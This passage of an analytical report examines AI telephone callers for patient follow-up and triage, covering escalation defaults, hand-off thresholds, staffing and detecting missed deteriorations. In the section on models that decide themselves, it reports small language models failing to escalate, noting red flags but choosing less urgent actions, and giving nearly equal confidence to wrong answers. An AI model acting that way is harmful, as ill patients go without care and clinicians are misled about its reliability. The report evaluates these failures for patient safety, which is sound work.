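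A patient who hangs up halfway may be bored or may be too ill to continue. In the British trial, the supervising clinician could take over if Dora had not collected enough information. When no supervisor is on the line, it is safest to send the unfinished call to a person instead of closing it.

### When Dora's default protects patients

Suppose a patient tells the Dutch version, Dora-NL1, that the eye feels "a bit scratchy". Dora would probably label this symptom as present but not clinically significant. If it still wasn't confident enough in the answer after two further attempts, it would label the symptom inconclusive, and the overall result would default to "potential clinical concerns". A question that Dora can't answer leads to the same default result.

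The default protects a patient whose answer is lost in traffic noise, or whose call drops before the question about floaters. It does not protect a patient whom the software has misunderstood with high confidence. It also did not help the two Dutch patients with floaters, because Dora accepted their later "no" as a clear answer. It fails in the same way when a patient gives a clear "no" to a badly worded question.

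The default therefore catches a misinterpreted reply only when the software has low confidence in its interpretation. Suppose the software misinterprets ten replies from patients with a serious symptom. If it has low confidence in only two of them, the default catches those two patients and misses the other eight. The score measures how well a patient's words match a known meaning, so it can be high when an ill patient's words match "no pain" perfectly.

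A stricter rule could prevent reports of floaters from being lost. If Dora had to repeat a question about a red-flag symptom, it would record a later "no" as inconclusive. Clinicians would then have to call some patients whose first answer was also "no" but was hard to hear.

Defaulting to caution also causes false alarms, and Wanten and colleagues suggest that it may have lowered Dora's specificity. One week after surgery, Dora raised 50 false alarms when judged against the clinicians' own calls, but only six symptom assessments were recorded as having incomplete information. Missing answers can therefore explain at most six of the false alarms, and the rest must have had other causes, such as cautious thresholds or questions that Dora couldn't answer.

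### Fixed rules throughout

Dora's current English service uses fixed rules throughout. Clinicians can read such rules before a hospital adopts them, and the same recorded answers always produce the same result.

The main objection is that patients describe symptoms in ways designers did not expect. Before building the Pennsylvania service, staff exchanged more than 2,000 text messages with 90 patients. Leitner and colleagues concluded from the range of concerns patients raised that a simple algorithm would probably not be enough.

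Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, tested software that searches text for a list of phrases signalling danger, contradiction or missing information. It recognised all 30 test phrases that contained its trigger words and none of the 30 paraphrases. The researchers had chosen paraphrases that avoided the trigger words, so a very low score was almost certain. The test shows that a phrase list has no other way to detect these signs when patients word them differently. It doesn't show how often real patients would do so.

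Fixed rules can also miss a combination of mild symptoms. Designers can write rules for combinations, as the Qingdao team did, but ten symptoms already form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. A simpler method is to give each symptom points and hand off the patient above a certain total, although a symptom not covered by the script's questions still adds no points.

### A language model that talks and a fixed rule that decides

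An AI caller can combine a language model, which can understand more varied descriptions, with a fixed rule that keeps the decision predictable. Moorfields Eye Hospital will test this design in its ten-language Dora trial. The Qingdao system already uses it in text, with a language model communicating with patients and rules generating the alerts. Nurses judged that 87.4% of 214 alerts needed further assessment or follow-up, so false alarms were fairly uncommon, but this figure doesn't measure how many patients needed help without triggering an alert.

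Janiszewski, Stopa and colleagues (2026), in *ALLMTS*, tested a similar division of work on 566 written notes like those a telephone triage nurse takes. The language model chose one of 314 nursing guidelines and answered that guideline's questions with true or false. A fixed rule then selected the most urgent level of care with a "true" answer.

| Method | Correct | Undertriage | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|
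| Language model alone | 47% | 10% | 44% |
| Language model given the guideline | 90% | 5% | 4% |
| Language model answers questions, fixed rule decides | 95% | 4% | 2% |

Giving the model the guideline produced most of the improvement. Adding the fixed rule reduced undertriage only from 5% to 4%, so its main advantage may be that a clinician can trace each decision to one question and answer.

The test also favoured the system because the guidelines' publisher wrote each case to test one question in a guideline. On two outside sets of cases, the system was correct only 41% and 58% of the time. Clinical experts thought those cases lacked detail and that a triagist would need to ask a clarifying question, which the system could not do.

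The system treats anything the note doesn't mention as absent, the opposite of Dora's default. This may be reasonable when a nurse has asked the questions and written a full note, but it would be dangerous in an AI caller, where a symptom may be missing from the record only because the patient didn't hear the question. Janiszewski and colleagues are developing an interactive version that can label an answer "unknown" and ask the patient or defer to a nurse.

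### Models that make the decision themselves

In Polaris, the supervisor models described earlier help decide whether to hand the patient to a clinician. The argument for this design is that a model can weigh mild symptoms together with the patient's history and choose the next question accordingly.

*From Days to Minutes* (2026), a study of home monitoring, offers some support. It compared an AI agent against fixed thresholds for vital signs such as blood pressure. The thresholds matched clinicians' judgment of urgency, on a four-level scale, in only 53.5% of cases. The agent detected 97.5% of emergencies, while individual clinicians detected 60.0% overall. But the agent worked from measurements, so it didn't have to get a reluctant patient to describe a symptom over the phone.

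Zheng and colleagues found much worse results when they gave five small language models invented healthcare scenarios. The models missed between 32% and 97% of the required hand-offs, even when told that a missed hand-off was more harmful than an unnecessary one. One model asked another question in 70% of the scenarios that required a hand-off. Models often named the red flag in their explanation but still chose a less urgent action. Their stated confidence was nearly as high for wrong decisions as for right ones, so relying on it would not solve the problem.

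These models were far smaller than the leading ones, and one researcher set the correct answers without review by clinicians, so the miss rates can't be applied to a commercial AI caller. They do show that recognising a danger and acting on it are separate abilities, which a hospital should test separately. Models also differ in clinical safety, with pass rates from 56% to 99% in *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of AI agents that communicate with patients.

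### Emergency rules outside the language model

Guan and colleagues propose that no language model should handle a possible emergency. In Healink, hard-coded indicators send the patient to a clinician before the model can respond. The researchers argue that this prevents delay and protects patients regardless of how they phrase the message or how confident the model is.

The argument about delay is convincing, but the one about phrasing is weaker, because software still has to recognise that "there's an elephant sitting on me" may mean chest pain. Guan and colleagues measured the quality of Healink's answers, not how many emergencies its indicators caught.

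Jha, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *MATRI*, provide better evidence on how much an early check can catch. Their chatbot for pregnant women and new mothers in India first checks for danger using rules and a search for similar meanings. If it finds none, a language model drafts an answer, which a second check can still replace with expert-written advice to seek care.

Across 450 test evaluations, the chatbot gave such advice in 239 of the 270 cases that needed care and in 24 of the 180 that didn't. The first check produced 103 of these 263 warnings, and the second produced 160. Even if all 103 were correct, the first check alone would have caught at most 38% of the cases that needed care. The full system caught 97% of immediate emergencies and 80% of problems that needed care the same day.

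This supports adding emergency rules to a model's judgement. The rules should be able to add a hand-off but never cancel one the model has recommended. Zheng and colleagues tested a version of this in which rules could make a model's decision more cautious. The share of missed hand-offs fell to between 12% and 24%, while 7% to 17% of the scenarios that needed no hand-off got one. But when the researchers left out scenarios with more than one acceptable action, the rules gave the largest model no overall benefit. The value of extra rules therefore depends on the model and on how many false alarms the hospital will accept.

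### A patient five days after bowel surgery

In an invented example, a surgeon removes part of a patient's bowel and joins the ends. On day 5, the patient reports mild pain, a poor appetite and "feeling a bit warm". Each symptom can be part of a normal recovery, but together they can also be early signs of a leak at the join, which can cause a life-threatening infection. The patient doesn't clearly need an ambulance, but someone from the surgical team should ring the patient the same day.

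| Design | What happens on the call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules throughout | The script records mild pain, doesn't cover appetite and asks about fever. The patient says "No, just a bit warm." | No-concern call, unless the rule also covers vague answers or combinations |
| Language model talks, fixed rule decides | The model asks for a temperature. The patient has no thermometer, so it records fever as unknown. | Hand-off if the rule treats "unknown" as a concern, as Dora's does; possibly a no-concern call if it treats "unknown" as absent |
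| Models decide | The models consider the three symptoms together with the operation and the day. | Same-day callback if they suspect a leak; no-concern call if they give more weight to "mild" and "a bit" |

Asking for a temperature would help the scripted caller, but a rule that flags only 38°C or more would still miss a reading of 37.8°C. A rule that hands off any patient with two or more mild symptoms in the first week after bowel surgery would include this patient, along with many who are recovering well.

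When a language model talks to the patient and a rule decides whether to hand off, the decision depends on what the model writes down. If the model records "a bit warm, no thermometer" as "no fever", even a cautious rule won't trigger a handoff.

A model that makes the decision itself has the best chance of connecting the symptoms, but it may also focus on the mild pain because the patient mentioned it first. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports this weakness in triage conversations. The model could also make different decisions for identical patients. When Janiszewski and colleagues ran 50 cases ten times each, the language model alone gave inconsistent urgency levels for ten cases, compared with three for the version with a fixed rule.

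The patient has reported nothing on Healink's emergency list, so the list would not trigger a handoff, but a comparison with an earlier call might. If the patient was eating normally and didn't feel warm on day 3, a rule that hands off anyone with two new or worsening symptoms would flag the day-5 call in any of the three designs. For that to work, the caller would have to ask about appetite and record "a bit warm" as a change.

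## How cautious should the threshold for handing off be?

An AI caller that hands off more patients will miss fewer who are ill, but it will save less work. The right threshold depends on how likely a patient is to be deteriorating and how much worse a miss is than a needless hand-off.

Let p be the chance that the patient is deteriorating, F the cost of a needless hand-off and M the cost of a missed deterioration. If the caller hands off, the expected cost is (1 − p) × F, because the hand-off is needless only if the patient is well. If it closes the call, the expected cost is p × M. Handing off is the better choice when the second cost is larger, which happens when

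p > F / (F + M)

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a needless hand-off, the threshold is a 1/201 chance of deteriorating, or about 0.5%. A patient with a 1% chance should then get a callback, but one with a 0.1% chance should not.

Pauker and Kassirer published the rule in 1975 for doctors deciding whether to treat a patient with an uncertain diagnosis. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) extended it to two thresholds. Doctors should do nothing below the lower one, order a test between the two, and treat at once above the upper one. A nurse's callback resembles the test, so an AI caller needs a low threshold for a callback and a higher one for sending the patient to an emergency department.

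M is easy to set too high, because it should include only the harm that a hand-off would have prevented. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) explains that the benefit of treatment is the difference between an ill patient's outcome with it and without it. *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models* (Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from ovarian cancer. It estimates that 95% of women with a missed cancer die or become severely ill, compared with 15% of those whose cancer is found, so the benefit of finding it is 80 percentage points. Needless surgery seriously harms 5% of the women who have it, so the threshold is 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%.

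### The value of the Dutch callbacks

One week after cataract surgery, Dora-NL1 flagged 51 of 87 patients, and clinicians who phoned the same patients found one who needed attention. Compared with flagging nobody, this caught one more patient but added 50 needless callbacks, which was worthwhile if M was more than 50 times F.

Fifty callbacks of ten minutes each would take a clinician more than eight hours, and some of the patients would worry. Saving someone's sight easily justifies that, but a small change to a patient's eye drops may not, and Wanten and colleagues counted such a change as a reason for attention. The figure of 50 is also very uncertain. If two of the 51 patients had needed attention, the callbacks would have been worthwhile at about 25 times F.

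It is also an average, but the rule applies to each patient. If only one in 1,000 patients flagged for asking a question Dora-NL1 couldn't answer was ill, calling them back would be worthwhile only if M were more than 999 times F. A hospital could find out what share of patients flagged for each reason were ill by recording the reason for each hand-off and what the clinician found.

The study provides little evidence that Dora-NL1 was right to clear the other 36 patients. The clinicians who phoned them judged that none needed attention, but with so few patients, the true rate of cleared patients who need attention could be as high as about 8%. That is above the threshold of 2% that applies if M is 50 times F.

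### Cataract patients and heart-failure patients

Suppose a hospital uses the same AI caller for patients recovering from routine cataract surgery and patients just discharged with heart failure. In both groups, the caller catches 90% of deteriorating patients and clears 85% of the others. The base rates in the table, 1% and 10%, are invented.

| Per 1,000 patients | After cataract surgery | After discharge with heart failure |
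|---|---|---|
| Deteriorating | 10 | 100 |
| Deteriorating and flagged | 9 | 90 |
| False alarms | 149 | 135 |
| Chance that a flagged patient is deteriorating | 6% | 40% |
| Chance that a cleared patient is deteriorating | 0.1% | 1.3% |

If a miss is 200 times as bad as a needless hand-off, the threshold is 0.5% for both groups. The caller is right to close the calls of the cataract patients it clears. But the heart-failure patients it clears have a 1.3% chance of deteriorating, so on average they should still get a callback. To bring their risk below 0.5% without raising more false alarms, the caller would have to catch at least 97 of the 100 deteriorating patients. In practice, the hospital would probably have to accept more false alarms, for example by handing off anyone who is even slightly more breathless than last week.

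The same answer can therefore justify a hand-off in one group and not in the other, even at the same probability threshold. For example, the same slightly raised result on a blood test for ovarian cancer means a 0.6% risk of cancer for a 45-year-old woman and a 3.1% risk for a 70-year-old (Nicholson, Funston and colleagues, 2025, *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?*).

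Setting a sensitivity target doesn't solve the problem, because the number of hand-offs needed to reach it also varies. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* tested a model that predicts deaths among intensive-care patients. To identify 90% of the deaths, the model had to flag 37 of every 100 patients in one database and 75 of every 100 in another.

### What the formula leaves out

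The formula treats every needless hand-off as equally harmful, but they do more harm when nurses are busy. In *Evaluation of wait-time-saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), Thompson, Levine and colleagues at the US Food and Drug Administration modelled queues for software that moves suspicious scans to the front of a radiologist's list. They say the method suits any algorithm that prioritises people on a yes-or-no result.

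In the simplest version of such a queue, the average wait depends on how much of the clinician's time the cases take up. If a nurse spends ten minutes on each callback, patients wait an average of 10 minutes when three flags arrive per hour, 50 minutes when five arrive, and more than three hours when 5.7 arrive. A slightly more cautious threshold that raised the rate from 5 to 5.7 flags per hour, a 14% increase, could therefore nearly quadruple the wait, including for patients who are seriously ill.

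The nurse can ring the most worrying patients first, but then others wait longer. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) found that, in simulations of brain scans, AI shortened waits for the conditions it looked for but could substantially lengthen them for other urgent ones. In a hospital with an AI caller, the patients who wait longer might be those who rang the ward themselves. Capacity can also change which patients should get help. *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models* (Singh, Shah and Vickers, 2023) showed that having only three intensive-care beds free reduced the benefit of a model for admitting patients and changed the best way to allocate the beds.

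The formula also needs accurate probabilities. If an AI caller estimates a risk of 0.4% for patients whose true risk is 1.2%, it will end calls that should have gone to a nurse under a 0.5% threshold. A model can rank patients well and still make this mistake. Hospitals will find it hard to check such small risks, because among 1,000 patients with a true risk of 0.5%, the number who deteriorate could easily be anywhere from one to ten. Dora doesn't estimate this risk, so its threshold is implicit in its rules about which symptoms count as significant.

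A single probability of "deterioration" also hides differences in harm. Suppose one patient has a 0.2% chance of a detached retina, and missing it would be 1,000 times as bad as a needless callback. Another has a 3% chance of mild inflammation, and missing that would be 20 times as bad as a needless callback. The expected harm of closing the call is then 2 times the harm of a needless callback for the first patient and 0.6 times for the second. Only the first should get a callback, although the second is 15 times as likely to have a problem.

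Patients may also stop answering after false alarms, which would make each false alarm more harmful. As an invented example, suppose one in ten heart-failure patients stops answering after a false alarm, and one in ten of those later has a deterioration that the caller would have caught. If M is 200F, each false alarm adds 2F in later misses. The total harm of a false alarm is then 3F, and the threshold rises from 0.5% to about 1.5%. *From Days to Minutes* notes that earlier monitoring systems lost many patients when they required active participation, but it doesn't attribute this to false alarms.

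### Sentinel and individual clinicians

*From Days to Minutes* also shows how much clinicians differ in caution. It describes Sentinel, an AI agent that rates readings from patients' home blood-pressure cuffs, oxygen sensors and scales. AnsibleHealth, the American company that developed Sentinel, ran it on 500 past readings from 340 patients with chronic illnesses. Three clinicians from a group of six rated each reading, and a majority agreed on 467. They judged that 104 of these required contact with the patient within a day, including 24 emergencies that required it within an hour.

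Sentinel flagged 92 of the 104 cases and raised 52 false alarms. A simpler system with fixed limits for each measurement flagged 102 and raised 148 false alarms. The simpler system caught ten more cases but raised 96 more false alarms, so by the threshold formula it is the better choice if a miss is more than about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

The researchers argue that so many alerts would overwhelm staff. In an earlier trial of daily telephone monitoring for heart failure, patients set off an average of 35 alerts each in six months. The fixed limits also had no emergency category, so they rated all 24 emergencies as able to wait up to a day.

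To compare Sentinel with individual clinicians, the researchers scored each clinician against the other two who had rated the same reading, when those two agreed. They scored Sentinel against the same pairs.

| | Emergencies identified | Emergency or urgent cases flagged | Overtriage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | 39 of 40 | 140 of 154 (91%) | 19% |
| Physician 1 | 7 of 9 | 25 of 30 (83%) | 16% |
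| Physician 2 | 4 of 6 | 14 of 22 (64%) | 5% |
| Physician 3 | 4 of 5 | 16 of 26 (62%) | 10% |
| Nurse practitioner 1 | 4 of 6 | 16 of 30 (53%) | 20% |
| Nurse practitioner 2 | 1 of 8 | 20 of 21 (95%) | 34% |
| Nurse practitioner 3 | 4 of 6 | 16 of 25 (64%) | 10% |

According to the paper's abstract, Sentinel outperformed every clinician on both kinds of sensitivity, but the second nurse practitioner flagged a larger share of the emergency and urgent cases. That nurse practitioner also overtriaged the most, and must have rated most of the emergencies as only urgent. Sentinel's 40 emergencies come from at most 24 separate readings, because the analysis counts a reading once for each clinician who rated it.

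The study was retrospective, so Sentinel's ratings did not affect anyone's care, and the researchers did not track what happened to the patients. The reference standard was also weak, because all three clinicians agreed on only 43% of readings. They worked from prepared summaries and typically spent less than half a minute on each, while Sentinel searched the patient's records for about a minute and a half.

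AnsibleHealth paid for the study, and its founder and chief executive conceived it. All six clinicians are among the paper's authors. Two physicians later reviewed the 17 cases in which Sentinel's rating was furthest above the majority's, and agreed after discussion that none was overtriage. But they could read Sentinel's reasoning while they decided, which may have influenced them.

### Who should set the threshold

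Clinicians are an obvious choice to set the threshold because they know what happens to patients whose illness is missed, but they disagree widely about how much risk to accept. The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) accepts that 1% to 2% of patients sent home with possible heart symptoms will have a major cardiac event within 30 days. Samuels, Cocchiarale and colleagues (2022), in *What is the acceptable miss rate for a major adverse cardiac event*, surveyed 126 people at an emergency-medicine conference, and half would accept no more than 0.1%. If used as the threshold for admitting a single patient, 1% to 2% implies that a miss is 50 to 100 times as bad as a needless admission, while 0.1% implies that it is about 1,000 times as bad.

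Samuels and colleagues suggest that fear of lawsuits may partly explain the caution. They also point out that most of the events in one study were procedures to reopen or bypass arteries, not deaths or heart attacks, which lowers M. Clinicians may disagree even when they share the same instructions. The six clinicians in the Sentinel study had the same written definitions, but the share of readings each rated as emergencies ranged from 0.8% to 16%.

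The operator (the hospital or company that runs the AI caller) knows how many callbacks its staff can make. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, a study of palliative care, set its threshold to produce a chosen number of alerts. This keeps the workload manageable, but the miss rate then depends on the patients. When the intensive-care model could flag only 10% of patients, it identified 52% of deaths in one database and 34% in the other. The operator also saves money when it hands off fewer patients, but the patient bears most of the harm from a miss.

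An outside body has less reason to favour fewer hand-offs, and could hold every hospital to the same standard. In 2015, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) lowered its threshold for urgent cancer referral in England and Wales from 5% to 3%. By the formula, this raised the implied value of M from 19 to about 32 times F. NICE relied on clinical consensus, and Nicholson and colleagues say the change has had little robust evaluation. They argue that the threshold should vary with the cost, harm and capacity of each type of investigation. Expert consensus can produce a poor rule. *Evaluation of the Marburg Heart Score and INTERCHEST score* reports that the Dutch chest-pain protocol came from expert opinion and that nobody validated it before services began using it.

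An outside body could set the highest risk at which a caller may close a call for each group of patients. It could also publish its evidence and the value of M relative to F that the limit implies. Clinicians could set stricter limits for particular complications, publish their estimates of harm, and explain how they took patients' views into account. Wynants and colleagues note that patients often value outcomes differently from doctors, and that the patients' views ultimately matter more.

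The operator would then have to provide enough staff to handle the resulting hand-offs. It should publish the caller's sensitivity and false-alarm rate for each patient group at several thresholds, along with callback waiting times and the date of every threshold change, so that outsiders can interpret a fall in hand-offs.

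## What has to happen after the AI hands a patient over?

A hand-off helps a patient only if a clinician acts on it in time. Studies of an AI caller's sensitivity count a patient as caught once the software flags them, whether or not anyone rings back. Reimagine Care, an American company that monitors cancer patients between visits, divides the work into five steps: capture the symptom report, understand it, prioritise it, act on it and document it. According to *Reimagine Care Pitches a "Travel Desk" for Patients Between Cancer Visits* (Caffrey, 2026), leaving steps unfinished limits how much symptom monitoring can improve survival and reduce hospital use. An AI caller mostly does the first three steps, so the benefit still depends on staff to act on the report and document it.

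### How much work Dora's flags create

In the British trial by Meinert and colleagues, a clinician immediately rang back every patient whom Dora flagged. Only 23 patients then needed a face-to-face appointment, and 21 needed a change in treatment.

Dora flagged 78 of 195 patients, a rate of 400 callbacks per 1,000 completed calls. The trial's cost analysis allowed ten minutes of a nurse's time for each callback and half an hour for each appointment. At those rates, 1,000 completed calls would lead to about 67 hours of callbacks and 59 hours of appointments. If a nurse phoned all 1,000 patients instead, the calls would take 167 hours. The ten minutes cover only the conversation, so reading reports, writing notes and redialling would add to the workload.

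*Evaluation of Routine Clinical Deployment of an Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Assistant* (Higham, Sideri and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later version, Dora R2, in everyday use at two English hospital trusts in 2022 and 2023. Six authors worked for Ufonia and a seventh was its director. Dora R2 flagged 446 of the 1,213 patients who completed the call, and 75 of those flags (17%) were correct. The paper doesn't define "correct" precisely, but it probably means that the patient's care had to change.

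| Setting | Callbacks per 1,000 completed calls | Nurse hours at ten minutes each | Patients who needed further care |
|---|---|---|---|
| British trial | 400 | 67 | 118 |
| Routine use in England | 368 | 61 | 62 |
| Dutch study, one week after surgery | 586 | 98 | 11 |

The last column allows only a rough comparison, because each study defined the need for care differently and the Dutch figure comes from a single patient. In routine use, a nurse would make about six callbacks to find one patient who needed action.

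The table also leaves out everyone who did not complete a call. Of every 1,000 eligible patients in the routine service, Dora cleared 485 and flagged 282. Another 92 answered but did not finish, and 141 never answered. If staff rang everyone Dora had not cleared, the 515 callbacks would take about 86 hours.

### When the callback comes late or nobody is free

Both English trusts aimed to ring flagged patients within 48 hours, but the article doesn't report how often they did. Two days is soon enough for a question about eye drops, but an infection inside the eye can destroy a patient's sight in that time. Higham and colleagues mention that Ufonia has proprietary ways to mark calls that may need faster review, but they don't explain how these work.

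A live transfer avoids the wait only if someone is free to take it. AJMC (2026) describes Kathy, an AI phone operator that answers calls for an American cancer practice during Monday-morning rushes and lunch hours, when patients would otherwise reach voicemail or give up. Kathy is probably better than voicemail, but it works at the times when nurses are least available. The practice therefore needs a nurse on hand during those hours for urgent calls, such as a patient on chemotherapy reporting a fever.

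British AI callers can direct patients to NHS 111, but patients may have to wait there too. In June 2026, the service answered 75.0% of calls within 60 seconds, down from 86.8% a year earlier, according to NHS England's *Integrated Urgent Care, England Aggregate Data Collection, June 2026* (2026). Callers abandoned 4.6% of calls after the automated menu. A clinician or clinical adviser spoke to the caller in 45.5% of triaged calls, so a patient who follows the AI's advice to ring 111 may not reach a clinician. The wait for a clinician to ring back can be much longer than the wait for 111 to answer.

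### Patients who do not answer

Higham and colleagues give two accounts of what happened to the 222 patients who never answered Dora. In their methods section, they describe a policy like the one for a missed clinic appointment, in which staff checked the patients' notes and discharged most of them. In their discussion section, they write that clinicians contacted these patients as part of routine care. Each account could be true of some of the patients, but the article doesn't report how many.

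Discharging a patient who misses a call is reasonable if they have recovered and forgotten about it, but dangerous if they are too ill to reach the phone. The hospital can't tell which is true from the missed call. Unanswered calls are also common. In the Beijing coronary trial, only 49.5% of attempted AI calls connected.

The clinician's callback can go unanswered too. If flagged patients answered it as often as patients answered Dora (86%), staff would fail to reach about 40 of the 282 patients flagged per 1,000, and about seven of those 40 would need further care. The true number of unreached patients may be lower, since people who have just spoken to Dora may expect another call. It could also be higher, because Dora tries evenings, weekends and every listed number, while a busy nurse may try only once. Before it hangs up, the AI caller could ask which number the clinician should ring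 and when the patient will be free.

### What the clinician reads and believes

One patient in the English evaluation had a fragment of the old lens left in the eye. The patient told Dora that the eye was white and painless with good vision, but asked about sensitivity to light. Dora flagged the call as a potential concern. Ufonia arranged for trained staff to check at least 10% of calls before the results went to the hospitals, and one of these reviewers changed the result to "no concerns", so the hospital received no flag.

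This patient was one of only four with a "no concerns" result whose care changed unexpectedly within two weeks. Higham and colleagues report that Ufonia responded by updating the reviewers' training and is adding automated safety checks.

People also lower correct urgency ratings after speaking to the patient, as some clinicians did when they reassessed NHS 111 callers. A hospital could require anyone who cancels a flag to give a written reason and to have done more than read the report.

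The opposite danger is that a clinician trusts the AI too readily. The evidence for this in AI calling is indirect. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, a review, describes a randomised trial of 2,164 outpatients in which one group spoke mainly to an audio chatbot, and a nurse stepped in when the software flagged uncertainty. Patients in this group were more satisfied than those who dealt only with nurses, and ratings of safety did not differ significantly. But the software failed to flag 6 of 40 replies later found to be uncertain or potentially harmful, so a nurse who relied on the flags would have had no reason to check those replies.

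An AI's explanation can also persuade clinicians. This was a weakness of the physicians' review of Sentinel's ratings. A study could measure the effect by having clinicians rate each case before and after seeing the AI's label.

A written summary can also be accurate but omit an important fact. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation's *Impact Report Volume 26* (2026) describes an AI system that writes handover summaries for doctors starting a shift in a cardiothoracic intensive care unit. Two physicians manually fact-checked 8,924 outputs and found them 98.4% accurate. If that means 98.4% of individual facts were correct, and errors are independent, about 28% of summaries with 20 facts would contain at least one error. Checking the facts in a summary also won't necessarily reveal that one is missing.

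An AI caller's report can also lose information before anyone summarises it, as happened to the two Dutch patients' first answers about floaters.

### The AI agent on Duke's cancer triage line

Duke Cancer Institute in North Carolina is putting an AI voice agent on its nurse triage line at all eight locations. Hughes (2026) reported on December 3, in *Duke Cancer Institute to roll out AI agent to nurse triage line*, that the share of calls going directly to triage nurses fell by nearly two-thirds in a pilot. Patients call this line themselves, so these are not follow-up calls.

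Yesil (2026), in *AI Voice Agents Cut Nurse Triage Workload*, reports that nurse triage workload fell from 75% to 26% of calls and projects a saving of 7,200 hours of triage staff time a year. The agent, Sage, collects intake information and filters out non-clinical requests. Yesil doesn't describe what the nurse receives when Sage passes on a call. Ellipsis Health, which makes Sage, says the agent adjusts its tone to the patient's emotional state, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Ellipsis Health banks $45M for AI care manager*. That may help patients talk, but it helps the nurse only if Sage also reports that the patient sounded distressed.

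The fall means that 490 of every 1,000 calls no longer go straight to a nurse. Many of these calls were probably about appointments and didn't need a nurse. Others may still reach a nurse after Sage has taken the details, since the figure covers only calls sent directly. Those patients could wait longer than before, or get through sooner because nurses have fewer calls to answer.

Yesil gives no figures for delays or missed urgent calls, and Duke does not appear to have published a study of the pilot. If 1% of the 490 calls were urgent, about five in every 1,000 callers would depend on Sage to recognise the urgency. One might ring to move an appointment and mention a slight fever, which during chemotherapy can be a sign of a life-threatening infection. Yesil also uses the example of a low-grade fever, and warns that fewer calls to nurses are not evidence of safer decisions. Duke could test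 this by comparing how long urgent callers waited to speak to a nurse before and after it introduced Sage.

### What a complete hand-off needs

In the earlier invented example, a patient reports mild pain, a poor appetite and "feeling a bit warm" five days after bowel surgery. If the AI caller correctly asks for a same-day callback, the request should go to a named person on duty, because staff who share an inbox can each assume that a colleague has dealt with it. Reimagine Care's text chatbot, Remi, has a similar rule for side effects of chemotherapy. It grades the symptom on a standard severity scale and immediately passes anything moderate or severe to an oncology nurse or advanced practice provider, according to an interview in Targeted Oncology (2026).

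The time limit should depend on the urgency and start when the AI flags the patient, not when someone opens the list. The limits below are examples, and a hospital would need to set its own for each operation.

| Hand-off | Receiver | Time limit | If the patient does not answer | If the receiver is unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live transfer, such as for sudden loss of vision | Nurse assigned to transfers | During the call | If the line drops, redial at once, then ring the emergency contact | On-call doctor; emergency department if nobody picks up |
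| Same-day callback, such as for a possible leak after bowel surgery | Named member of the surgical team | Four hours | Three attempts within the limit, then the emergency contact and a senior clinician's decision | On-call surgeon |
| Routine review, such as for an inaudible answer about mild redness | Named clinic nurse | Two working days | Attempts at different times of day, then a letter | Another named nurse |

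A flagged patient should stay on the list even after missed calls. If the symptom was serious enough, the senior clinician may have to ask the ambulance service to check on the patient at home.

The surgical nurse who rings the bowel patient should have the full transcript, with the words that caused the flag at the top. A nurse who reads "a bit warm, no thermometer" would ask about shivering, but one who reads "no fever" might not. The handover should also list the questions that the patient did not answer or the AI did not ask.

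A hospital needs backup cover whenever its AI caller rings patients. *The Potential of Large Language Models in Gynecologic Oncology Telephone Triage* notes that British cancer services must give patients on chemotherapy and similar drugs 24-hour access to specialist advice. A surgical department without such cover could limit the AI's calls to times when its staff can respond. Otherwise, a call on Friday evening could produce a flag that nobody reads until Monday, after a 48-hour limit has passed.

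Before hanging up, the AI caller should tell the patient when to expect the callback, who to ring if it doesn't come, and which changes mean they should ring 999 instead of waiting. This safety-netting can still help when every other step has failed. The patient with the lens fragment, whose flag the reviewer had removed, developed new symptoms after the call and went promptly to the hospital, as Dora had advised.

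## How can a missed deterioration be found after the call?

Missed deteriorations are harder to count than false alarms. When an AI caller flags a patient, a clinician usually calls back and soon learns whether the flag was right. Nobody calls the patients it clears, so the hospital learns of a miss only if the patient comes back or someone checks for missed cases.

### How checking only flagged patients hides the misses

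The NHS 111 calls about suspected Covid-19 show how large the effect can be, because Marincowitz and colleagues followed up the patients whom triage had reassured as well as the others. Of 40,261 patients, 1,200 died or needed organ support within 30 days. The service had advised an ambulance or urgent assessment for 890 of them and had told the other 310 to look after themselves or wait for a non-urgent assessment.

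The table shows what the researchers would have concluded if they had checked fewer patients.

| Patients checked | Seriously ill patients found | Apparent sensitivity | Apparent specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only those rated urgent | 890 | 100% | 0% |
| Those rated urgent and a random tenth of the rest | 921 | 97% | 14% |
| Everyone | 1,200 | 74% | 62% |

In the first row, sensitivity is 100% however many ill patients the service misses, because the only ill patients found are those it caught. Statisticians call this verification bias. The sensitivity in the second row is still far too high, but the researchers could correct it. Each of the 31 extra patients stands for ten, so the true number of misses is about 310, and sensitivity falls to 74%. The correction works only if staff choose the tenth at random. If they choose the patients who sounded worrying, nobody knows how many others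 each one stands for.

### Matching calls to later records

Outcome linkage finds serious illness even in patients who never complain or answer a follow-up call. Marincowitz and colleagues used patients' NHS numbers to match calls to emergency visits, hospital admissions, intensive care and death registrations. This method can still miss patients who get worse at home or see only a GP.

A search for missed deterioration can overlook patients who later go to a different hospital. Liberman and Newman-Toker (2018), in *Symptom-Disease Pair Analysis of Diagnostic Error (SPADE)*, cite a study of five health systems in which 25% of patients who returned to an emergency department went to a different system. In another study, 37% of patients with a missed brain haemorrhage returned to a different hospital. A hospital that searches only its own records may therefore miss the patients it most needs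 to find, although it can still see whether its numbers are rising or falling.

The number of misses found also depends on how long after the call the search continues. Marincowitz and colleagues found a sensitivity of 81% for deaths and organ support within three days of the call and 74% within 30 days. I estimate from their figures that a three-day search would have found only about 60 of the 310 misses. But some of the other 250 patients may have been well enough to stay at home when they called.

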